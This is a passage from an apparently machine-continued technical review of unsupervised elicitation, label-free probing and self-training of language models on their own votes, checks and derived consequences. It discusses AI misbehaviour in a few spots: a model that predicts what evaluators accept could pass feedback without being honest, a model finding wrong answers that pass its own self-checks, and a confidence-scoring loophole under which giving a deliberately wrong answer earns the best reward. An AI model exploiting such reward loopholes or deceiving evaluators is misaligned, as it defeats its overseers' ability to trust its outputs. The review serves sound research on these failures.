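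Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to predict what particular groups think. They told Llama 3.1 70B which group to consider, such as Republicans or the people of a country, and ran the search without any survey answers. When given the resulting labels as examples, the model correctly predicted political groups' opinions on new questions 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when given the groups' real majority answers. For countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%. The method improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not significantly for Independents, perhaps because their opinions follow less of a pattern.

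This is useful for predicting opinions, but it confirms Farquhar and colleagues' concern about consistency. Democrats and Republicans often disagree, and the same procedure can find a coherent set of answers for each. When a developer asks for the truth, the search will return whichever outlook the question makes most prominent in the model, and a high score does not show that this outlook is correct.

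### Planted opinions and political leaning

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something other than truth is prominent. They compared CCS, PCA, prompting with bootstrapped labels and several other methods. Instead of ICM, which is slow, they used bootstrapping, which produces labels of similar accuracy.

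In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to say which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution shifted accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing its tense shifted it by less than two. So a distracting feature does harm only if the model represents it strongly, as it seems to do with other people's opinions.

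Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on the LIAR dataset, which contains real political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They used a version in which a statement's accuracy was unrelated to whether it was left-wing or right-wing. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods gave labels that followed political leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly all the methods still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles, which combine the 128 or 256 directions in which the activations vary most.

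This failure may arise partly because a fairly small model that has to answer without reasoning has little information about whether a politician's claim is accurate, which would make political leaning the stronger signal. But the model must have represented something about accuracy, because the ensembles detected it.

The ensembles did not solve the problem in general. Canavan and colleagues asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. The ensembles' labels matched whether a comment was toxic about as well as, or better than, whether it was sexually explicit. The only exception this time was bootstrapped prompting, which had failed on LIAR. A developer would need labels to find out which method to trust on which questions.

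Another attempted repair changes step 3 of CCS. The subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two texts of a pair, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be truth. Its method sorts the pairs into clusters and then subtracts the averages within each cluster, which should also remove a feature like Banana or Shed. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with the professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

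CCS can also fail without any distraction if the training statements vary too little in whether they are true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, which someone has to construct. If every solution in the training set is correct, the text ending in "True" is always the true one, so subtracting the average for texts ending in "True" also removes the information about truth. CCS and PCA did perform significantly worse when trained on such sets. They did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, although the same argument predicts failure there too.

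### Questions without a right answer

Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These political claims are not true or false in the way a sum is. A good method would therefore give them scores in the middle, between high scores for correct solutions and low scores for wrong ones.

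They measured this by how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. If *G* is the set of scores for mathematics, *P* the set for politics, and *X* an equal mixture of the two, then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}, \qquad \text{Var}(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2$$

where Var is the variance and μ the average. Some invented cases show how it behaves when half the mathematics solutions are correct and score +1, and the other half are wrong and score −1:

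| Scores for the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| All +3 | 18% |

Every method that used no correct labels for these statements scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. These tests used Llama 3.1 70B, so the low scores are not due to a small model. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues' own summary of the work, reports that bootstrapped prompting labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct (the second row of the table). Some other methods mainly separated mathematics from politics (the third row). Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic and that such a large difference between the two kinds of statement made methods more likely to separate them by topic.

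The overconfidence is more worrying for training. Fine-tuning a model on the bootstrapped labels would teach it to treat one side's values as facts, with about as much confidence as it has in arithmetic. Majority voting can similarly turn a guess about an obscure poet's birthplace into a firm belief, but that question has a correct answer.

### Failures that nobody would notice

The published accuracies of the probes rely on a small amount of information from the correct answers. CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true, so a probe that is right 70% of the time under one reading is right 30% of the time under the other. Burns and colleagues reported the higher accuracy, Farquhar and colleagues also used correct answers to choose the reading, and Canavan and colleagues picked the direction with the higher AUROC. Canavan and colleagues also chose which layer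 to probe by how well CCS performed there on ordinary mathematics problems.

Choosing between two directions takes only one bit of information. For a probe that is right 70% of the time, 15 labelled examples would identify the better direction with about 95% probability. Burns and colleagues also describe how conjunctions could, in principle, identify it without labels. Since "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, conjunctions should fall more often into the false group.

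Neither approach helps if the probe has found the wrong feature. On LIAR, a probe that perfectly tracked political leaning would be right about half the time, whichever leaning it treated as true. A developer with labels for those statements would notice at once, but one without them would see a probe with a low loss, or a set of labels that the model can confidently predict from each other, and have no reason to suspect a problem. Testing the method on familiar benchmarks would not help much, because it could do well there and still fail on the questions that matter. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice, where it might seem to work until it failed catastrophically.

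These methods are therefore circular in a different way from voting. A majority vote can reinforce a wrong answer, but normally it still answers the question the developer asked. A search for coherence can find answers to a different question, such as whether a statement is left-wing, and still score highly on coherence.

Labels reduce this danger but do not remove it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even perfectly correct feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model, because a model that predicts what its evaluators will accept would get the same feedback.

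### Whether truth usually stands out enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that truth is often salient enough for them to work. Representing which statements are true helps a model predict text about the world, whereas a pattern such as "Banana" appearing after half of all film reviews doesn't occur in ordinary text. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes worked well with a single contrast pair, and that PCA, which doesn't use consistency, reached 70.1% accuracy against 71.2% for CCS. Both results suggest that truth is among the most prominent differences between a statement and its negation on ordinary questions. They also suggest that the consistency term contributes little. A probe fitted to one task often worked on a very different one, so it had not just learned the quirks of a single dataset.

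ICM's results on mathematics and blog posts support the same conclusion, as does the small effect of punctuation and tense in Canavan and colleagues' tests. When Wen and colleagues started ICM on TruthfulQA with all the initial labels wrong, its final accuracy fell only moderately, because the search corrected most of the early mistakes.

But most of this evidence comes from balanced sets of true and false statements, on questions whose answers people broadly agree on. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple label-free methods may fail where a false human belief is both consistent and salient. This is the case that matters for confident errors, because what most people believe could easily be more salient than what is true.

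ICM's score on TruthfulQA is the best evidence that a method without labels can still find the truth where misconceptions are popular. If a 70-billion-parameter model can judge 91% of the answers correctly after training on its own labels, it must represent many popular misconceptions as false. The leak in the contradiction rule weakens this evidence, as do the benchmark's age and how easily simple rules pick out its correct answers.

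A fairer test would use recent misconceptions that appear in the model's training data far more often than their corrections. A probe fitted with labels would first confirm that the model's activations distinguish the true claims from the false ones. If a label-free method then also gave the true answers, it would have recovered the truth despite a strong competing signal. If it gave the popular answers, training on its labels would teach the model to repeat misconceptions that its activations already distinguished from the truth.

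## Experiments in which self-training corrected errors

A vote on one question returns the model's most common answer to it, so the vote cannot correct that answer when it is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that votes on other questions can correct it, because developers train on hundreds of questions at once and every update changes weights that the model uses for all of them.

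If self-training only sharpened a model, so that it gave its majority answer every time, its accuracy could never exceed that of its original majority vote. He and colleagues report that two models exceeded it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, the majority of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After the model trained on its own votes on the same problems, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. The larger gap amounts to about five problems. An awkward answer format might have lowered the original vote's accuracy, but luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation.

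### Why wrong votes can cancel out

An update is a long list of small changes, one for each weight. Each problem contributes its own list, called a gradient, and training adds these together. The vote gives the same gradient as an answer key would when it is right, and when it is wrong, the difference between the two gradients is an error. The sum of these errors is how far the whole update differs from the one an answer key would produce.

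If *B* arrows have typical length *s*, and ρ measures how far they point the same way on average, then

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B\,s^2\,\big[\,1 + (B-1)\,\rho\,\big]$$

Unrelated arrows (ρ = 0) largely cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of *B*. Arrows with even a slight common direction eventually grow in proportion to *B*. For illustration, suppose that half the votes are wrong, that all arrows and errors have the same length, and that ρ is 0.022 for the answer-key arrows. The total error, as a share of the answer-key update, is then:

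| Problems per update | Errors unrelated (ρ = 0) | Errors as aligned as the answer-key arrows (ρ = 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 28% | 54% |
| 2,560 | 9% | 50% |

With unrelated errors, a larger batch brings the vote's update closer to the answer key's. With aligned errors, it hardly helps.

Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities in Qwen3-4B-Base. The answer-key arrows had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the model's majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors had an alignment below 0.0005, about the same as that of arrows from a random reward.

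They also found that a problem's own arrow has little influence on the model's answers to it. With 64 problems per update, it accounted for 0.2% to 0.8% of the change by a measure that grows with the square of the shift, which corresponds to roughly 4% to 9% of the shift's size. The vote was wrong on 76 problems in the first training batch, but they estimate that the update raised the chance of a right answer on 82% of those.

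### Testing the explanation

To compare votes with an answer key, they computed both updates from the same responses. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Even two answer-key updates from different halves of the problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model, because most of each arrow is specific to its problem. To correct for this, they estimated the cosine between the average updates as

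$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

where *X* is the agreement between votes on one half and the key on the other, *Y* is the agreement between the key on both halves, and *Z* is the agreement between votes on both halves. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 0.997. On all five models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimate was 1 within the margin of error.

The best evidence that alignment matters more than the number of errors comes from corrupting an answer key on purpose. These are results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

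| Reward | Rewards that differ from the key | Estimated cosine with the key's update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Key, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Key, flipped for the longest right and shortest wrong responses | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Key, flipped by the same length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.902 |

Self-certainty did worse than voting because it favours the same kind of response on every problem. For Qwen2.5-7B its cosine was only 0.54, mostly because the reward also depended on length.

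The main comparison leaves out problems on which the model's responses were all right or all wrong, because an answer key produces no update there. This makes the votes look better, since a vote often still produces an update on those problems. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the misdirected part of the vote's update rose from 43% to 75% of the size of the answer key's update, although the estimated cosine between the average updates remained close to 1.

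### What the repaired answers show

The cosines describe only single updates, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes for 20 steps and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, nearly all of which were absent from the training data. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 problems. After training, it was right on 13 of these, but it had become wrong on three of the other 68. Sampling luck can also change a majority, but when the researchers compared two halves of the trained model's samples, only 7% of the majorities that were wrong in one half were right in the other, compared with 20% between the untrained and trained models.

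If a model's belief is its most common answer, this result meets the standard set out at the beginning. Without outside information, training corrected more favoured answers than it spoiled. It corrected far fewer than an answer key did, however. These are the gains on all 500 problems:

| Training signal | Single answers | Majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | +23.7 points | +2.6 points |
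| Answer key | +26.2 points | +9.9 points |

Training on the model's own votes improved its single answers 90% as much as training on the answer key did, but improved its majority answers only about a quarter as much. Training on votes mostly brought the model's answers into line with beliefs it already had.

A right answer that appears only after training can reflect several kinds of improvement:

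| What improved | Invented example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The model worked out 42 but did not state it where the scorer looks | The gain disappears with a better prompt or scoring by hand |
| Access to a belief | The model favoured Canberra but often said Sydney | Single answers improve, while the majority answer stays the same |
| Reasoning habit | The model starts to check its units | Majority answers improve on new problems that need the same skill |
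| Belief about a fact | The model favoured Sydney and now favours Canberra | The favoured answer changes however one asks, with nothing in the question to work it out from |

The 13 repairs seem to reflect better reasoning habits, because the majority answers changed and the problems were new. Better formatting may also have contributed. In a matching run with the answer key, a program could read a final answer in 67% of the responses to training problems at the first step and 84% by the eighth. Unreadable answers do not count in the vote, so a right answer could lose because the model had formatted it badly. None of the repairs required a new fact about the world, since each question contained what the model needed.

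Wilson and colleagues caution that they trained only one model, for 26 steps, with two runs per reward. Their runs therefore cover the early gains and end well before the collapses that other groups saw on large training sets. Errors at different steps also pointed slightly in the same direction (an average cosine of 0.03, against 0.001 for a random reward), so they built up a little faster than chance would predict. Doubling the number of problems per update did not close the gap with training on the answer key. They also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the votes may account for less of the improvement than it seems.

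### Training on problems with wrong votes

He and colleagues found that training on a single problem could correct the answer to another. Canceling errors can't explain this, because errors can only cancel when an update covers many problems. They chose six problems from MATH-500 on which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, with the same settings as in their 25 single-problem runs. Each copy became more confident in its wrong answer, but its greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

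Those two problems are the same two that changed from wrong to right among those 25 runs, apparently because the model favoured a right solution to each from the start. Training on an unrelated problem probably made it more likely to give responses it already favoured. If so, the training improved its access to existing beliefs. If the test had included problems where the model's most confident response was wrong, the same tendency could have done harm.

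A larger version used 32 problems from DAPO-17k on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the model voted with eight samples. One or two of the votes were right at a few early steps, and none were after 100 steps. Although the run entrenched errors on these 32 problems, scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

The wrong votes cannot have taught the model any right answers, so the gain must have come from something that right and wrong votes both reward. Answer format is a plausible candidate, because a response must state a readable answer to match any vote. The measurements by Wilson and colleagues fit this explanation. On problems where the majority was wrong, the arrows from the votes still had an average alignment of 0.009, even though the errors in them were unrelated. A run that rewarded any readable answer at random would show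 how much of the improvement depends on the votes.

### Why small training sets stay stable

The 32-problem run did not collapse, and neither did other runs on small sets. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable and raised scores on AMC and AIME.

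Their explanation is that a small set leads the model to memorise answers to particular problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a collapsed model has by definition moved away from its starting point, so the larger divergence could be a result of the collapse instead of its cause.

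Another possible reason is that training on a small set soon stops having much effect. In 600 steps, the model sees each of 32 problems 600 times, but each of 512 problems only about 38 times. When problems repeat this often, all eight samples for each one soon agree, and a unanimous vote produces no update under a method such as GRPO. This would also resolve an apparent conflict with Wilson and colleagues, who expect errors to accumulate when a developer reuses the same problems, because the errors may accumulate only until the samples all agree. A developer could test this by measuring the size of the updates over time.

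### When checking is easier than solving

If a model recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them, its own checks are a better training signal than a majority vote among its answers. In a Countdown puzzle, for example, the solver has to combine numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 3, 7, 8 and 25 to make 76. Four numbers allow 7,680 combinations of order, operators and brackets, but checking that 25 × 3 + 8 − 7 = 76 takes one short calculation.

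Suppose a model solves a puzzle in one of 16 attempts, and its checks are right 90% of the time. A majority vote would give the right attempt no reward if any wrong answer came up twice. With self-checking, the right attempt has a 90% chance of a reward, and each wrong attempt has a 10% chance. Training therefore makes the right solution more likely, even though the model almost always gets the puzzle wrong.

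He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base in this way on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. After each attempt, the model received a prompt listing the rules and judged whether the expression satisfied them. Both models became much more accurate than copies trained on average log-probability. Around step 200, the model's judgments matched a program's results less often, as the model began to find wrong answers that passed its own checks. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising.

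The quality of the checks also depended on the model and the prompt's wording. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded only with the more detailed of two checking prompts, which described each step and told it not to look for a new solution. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, improving from above 60% to above 80%.

He et al. classify this reward as external, along with rewards from compilers and proof checkers. That label is misleading because they define an external reward as one that does not depend on the model's internal state, and here the model gives the verdict. They argue correctly that a program checking arithmetic stays equally reliable as the model changes, but the drop around step 200 shows that the model did not. The label does capture one difference from voting, since the rules of Countdown determine what counts as right and the developer supplied those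 rules in the prompt. But the developer supplied no answers, so the reward is a self-derived truth signal.

If the signal counts as self-derived, the result strengthens the case that such signals can improve beliefs. The model learned to solve new puzzles that it had mostly failed before, without anyone or anything external judging its answers. The improvement was most likely in its method of searching for solutions. He and colleagues do not report majority answers for these runs, so part of the gain may come from access to solutions the model already favoured.

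The approach depends on the model being able to check its answer using the question itself. To check "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a model without access to documents has to rely on the same memory that produced the answer. If it remembers Sydney, its check will reject Canberra.

### Deriving consequences and removing contradictions

A model can sometimes test a remembered fact against other things it remembers. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, trained Llama 2 7B on the results of such tests. The version without outside information works as follows:

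1. The model writes a varied set of claims.
2. For each claim, it writes statements that would follow from it and statements that would contradict it.
3. It estimates the probability that each statement is true on its own.
4. A search finds the most probable set of true/false labels that respects those logical relations.
5. The model trains on the labelled statements.

Suppose the model gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.6. It gives a consequence, "Australia's parliament meets in Sydney", only 0.2, and a contradictory claim, "Canberra is the capital of Australia", 0.7. If the Sydney claim is true, the consequence must be true and the Canberra claim false, so the labels have a score of

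$$0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.036$$

If it is false, the best labels make the consequence false and the Canberra claim true, for a score of

$$0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.224$$

The search therefore labels the Sydney claim false, although the model, given that claim alone, rated it more likely true than false. If the model instead gave the parliament claim 0.7 and the Canberra claim 0.3, the scores would be 0.294 for true and 0.196 for false, and training would reinforce the error.

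Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method, without the search in step 4, helps if seeing a correct answer to a related question multiplies the model's chance of answering the target question correctly by more than 1/*p* on average, where the model's related answers are right with probability at least *p*. With *p* = 0.8, for example, a 0.4 chance of answering correctly would have to rise above 0.5. An isolated fact doesn't meet this condition because related answers provide little evidence about it, and an entrenched misconception may not meet it because the related answers are wrong too.

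They tested the method on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompting with four examples | 71.7% |
| Training on the model's own claims only | 80.0% |
| Adding consequences and contradictions, without the search for consistent labels | 77.5% |
| Full method | 83.5% |

This is the most direct evidence here that self-training can improve a model's verdicts on facts. But training on the original claims alone, with labels based on the model's own confidence, produced 8.3 of the 11.8 points gained. The logical steps added the other 3.5, which is within the variation between runs. The prompted model's answers may also have poorly reflected what Llama believed. Shrivastava and colleagues found with other true/false tasks that even examples with random labels can bring out much of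 what a model can already do.

A harder test used pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 73.0%, but training on the original claims alone raised it to 72.2%. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34% to 19%. The published figures imply that the share in which it called both false rose from about 18% to 28%, so part of the apparent gain in coherence came from the model answering "false" more often.

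Training on logical consequences helped much more when the developer supplied a new fact. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", Llama could name the child from the parent only 2.2% of the time. This rose to 48.3% when it also trained on consequences it had derived from those statements, including the reversed statements. This shows that training can add correct beliefs when they follow from beliefs the model already has.

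In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), including Jacob Andreas, who also worked on the earlier deductive closure training, propose training models for consistency across related questions in general. They write that this constrains behaviours a model can already produce and does not teach it new ones, which suggests that it improves access to existing beliefs more than it adds new ones. They also warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, and recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training on reliable data or limiting how far the model may drift. The paper presents no new experiment on facts.

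Its formula for factual consistency can introduce errors, because it requires opposite verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" contradict each other and are both false, but a model trained to satisfy the formula would have to accept one of them. The rule used by Akyürek and colleagues avoids this by allowing both statements to be false.

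### Whether any of this extends to misconceptions

None of these experiments shows self-training correcting factual misconceptions. Most use mathematics, where a question contains what the model needs to work out the answer. CREAK tests facts, but Akyürek and colleagues do not report how the method affected claims that Llama was confidently wrong about. They acknowledge that the method may perpetuate false claims in some areas without their evaluation detecting the problem.

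Wilson and colleagues expect training on votes to fall furthest short of training on an answer key where errors recur across many questions, and give widely shared misconceptions as an example. But a mistake that many people make does not necessarily push the weights the same way on many questions. The updates from a model's errors about Einstein's schooling and about cracking knuckles might well cancel out. Cancellation only limits the damage, though. To correct an answer, the updates from other questions must also push it toward the truth. They do in mathematics, because problems share methods, but learning the right answer about knuckles does little to correct a wrong answer about Einstein.

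Deriving consequences is more promising for misconceptions that conflict with the model's other beliefs. A model that repeats the story that Einstein failed mathematics at school may also have learned that he was studying calculus in his early teens. If it recognises the conflict and is more confident about the calculus, a search for consistent labels could reject the story. If the model has learned only the story, or has also learned false details that fit it, the search cannot correct the error.

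A researcher could test this by collecting misconceptions that a model favours however one asks, then asking neutral questions to find which ones conflict with its other beliefs. After training the model on consequences without outside labels, the researcher would compare how often it corrected the conflicting misconceptions and the others. If it corrected the conflicting ones, that would show that a model can repair false beliefs about the world by inference. If it corrected the others just as often, that would suggest a different cause, such as a general tendency to call popular claims false. The researcher could detect that tendency by also testing a matching set of popular but true claims.

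## Experiments that add information from outside the model

Comparing a model's answers with each other will not expose a misconception that fits everything else the model believes. Several groups have therefore added information from outside the model. Some also kept a signal derived from the model itself, which helps to show what that signal lacked.

### A few true labels

Wang and colleagues, who used a masking experiment to trace the collapse of voting to wrong votes, also tested training with true answers to only 20% of the problems. On DAPO-17k, that is about 3,500 answers per pass through the data.

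An obvious plan is to buy answers to the problems on which the model seems least certain, such as those where its samples have the highest entropy. But this passes over confident errors, because they have low entropy. Wang and colleagues instead ask how much the true answer would change the update. For eight samples, their corrective advantage gap is

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(A_i^{\text{key}} - A_i^{\text{vote}}\big)^2}$$

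where the *A<sub>i</sub>* are the GRPO values that push each sample up or down. Some invented votes show how the two criteria differ:

| Eight sampled answers | Entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Eight the same and wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Seven the same and wrong, one right | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Five the same and wrong, two right, one other | 0.90 | 5.28 |
| Five right, three different wrong ones | 1.07 | 0 |
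| Two the same and wrong, one right, five others all different | 1.91 | 4.41 |

A developer who chose by entropy would pay for the fourth problem before the second, even though the vote on the fourth is already right. The gap is largest for the second problem, where the vote pushes every sample in exactly the wrong direction.

When the model's answers are unanimous and wrong, as in the first row, neither the vote nor the answer key produces an update. Obtaining the true answer would therefore not help if it were used only as a reward.

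Nobody can calculate the gap without knowing the answer, so Wang and colleagues predict it. Their method, CARE, works as follows:

1. The model answers each problem in a batch eight times.
2. A small classifier estimates how likely each majority answer is to be right, using the model's activations, the spread of its answers and their length. The problems with the highest estimates, usually a quarter of the batch, keep their votes as labels.
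3. For the other problems, a second classifier estimates how many of the minority answers are right, which gives an expected gap. The developer buys the true answers where this is largest, up to the 20% limit.
4. The developer drops the remaining problems, usually more than half the batch, and trains the model on the rest. The purchased answers also train the two classifiers.

These are average scores on six sets of competition mathematics and on the logic puzzles:

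| Model and task | Votes only | 20% labels, chosen at random | 20% labels, highest entropy | CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.5% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 32.0% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 36.5% | 35.5% | 36.9% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic puzzles | 3.6% | 6.4% | 4.1% | 21.0% | 20.9% |
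| Qwen3-8B, logic puzzles | 9.4% | 10.5% | 29.8% | 91.0% | 92.7% |

On mathematics, adding true answers for a random fifth of the problems barely improved results over voting alone, probably because wrong votes on the other problems still harmed training. CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between voting and full supervision. With 40% of the labels, the smallest model did as well as it did with full supervision.

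Choosing the right problems explains only part of this. Wang and colleagues also used the answer key to select problems by their exact gap and kept the votes on all the others. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, this method scored 39.5%, four points below CARE. CARE had only estimates of the gap, so its lead probably comes from dropping doubtful votes. The random and high-entropy selections also did better when the models trained on the purchased answers alone. For Qwen3-1.7B on the logic puzzles, CARE kept no votes and still matched full supervision. On mathematics, however, removing the votes from CARE lowered its scores.

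### A second model

A second model is cheaper to consult than an expert, and it may have information the first model lacks. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this difference to build a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on labelled answers converts the second model's activations into an error score. The final score is a weighted average of this error score and one from a probe on the first model. For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this method raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

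The second model's size seems to matter more than its independence. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, an ordinary probe scored 0.825. Adding a three-billion-parameter model raised the score to 0.836 with another Qwen and 0.845 with a Llama. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, but a probe on that model alone scored 0.874.

Other studies report much more overlap between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, while guessing would give 13%.

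Much of the disagreement could come from how the studies count. Suppose model A is wrong on 1,000 questions and repeats its wrong answer every time. Model B is wrong on 400 of these, and on another 200 that A gets right. On 200 of the 400 questions both get wrong, B's usual answer matches A's, and on 100 of those B never varies either. Tan and colleagues' measure counts only those 100, out of A's 1,000 errors, which gives 10%. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, which gives 200 out of 400, or 50%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by all questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 200 out of 1,200, or 17%.

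The tasks also differ. In Tan and colleagues' tests, models wrote their own answers, and wrong answers are less likely to match in that format than on multiple-choice questions. The 9.6% also comes from a single pair of models from different developers, one five times larger than the other, while Kim and colleagues' averages include closely related models.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after allowing for shared developers. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error.

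Forecasts need yet another measure, because sensible forecasters all miss in the same direction when something unexpected happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, but a high correlation doesn't show that the models share a false belief.

A panel of models works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) took 12 answers per problem from Qwen3-235B and compared two ways of choosing one. On AIME 2024, Qwen's own majority answer was right 36.7% of the time, while the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was right 56.7% of the time, a gain of six problems out of 30. On the science questions in GPQA, the panel raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 35.9%.

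Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of the 60 AIME problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure to the test's ten-option format, but the subject matter or a scoring fault is a likelier explanation. Wrong answers should coincide more often when there are fewer options, and GPQA has only four. The panel's accuracy was also low for these models, at 46% on MMLU-Pro and 37% on GPQA, and a right answer that the scorer misread could count as a shared error.

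Voting can also be less accurate than asking the best model, because a simple vote counts every model equally. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 recent models on four-option legal questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so in a vote, several weak models could overrule the best one.

A second model offers the least protection against misconceptions that are common in training text. If every model on a panel has learned that Einstein failed mathematics at school, they will all agree, and adding more such models will only make the false story look better supported. Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right when it shared their errors. Switching to another company's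 model may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one.

### Answer keys that train confidence

Developers can also use an answer key to teach a model how sure to be. The model states a confidence *c* with each answer, and the reward depends on both *c* and whether the answer is right. A scoring rule is called proper if the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. The Brier score is a common example. It penalises the squared distance between *c* and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so the average reward is

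$$-\,p\,(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2$$

The expected score is highest at *c* = *p*, where it equals −*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* = 0, this maximum is zero, the best possible score, so a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer can close this loophole, but only if the Brier penalty is not too large. The best average rewards are:

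| Chance of being right | Brier penalty only | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus twice the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An honest attempt always has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error under the single penalty, but under the double penalty a deliberate error has the higher expected reward whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of being right.

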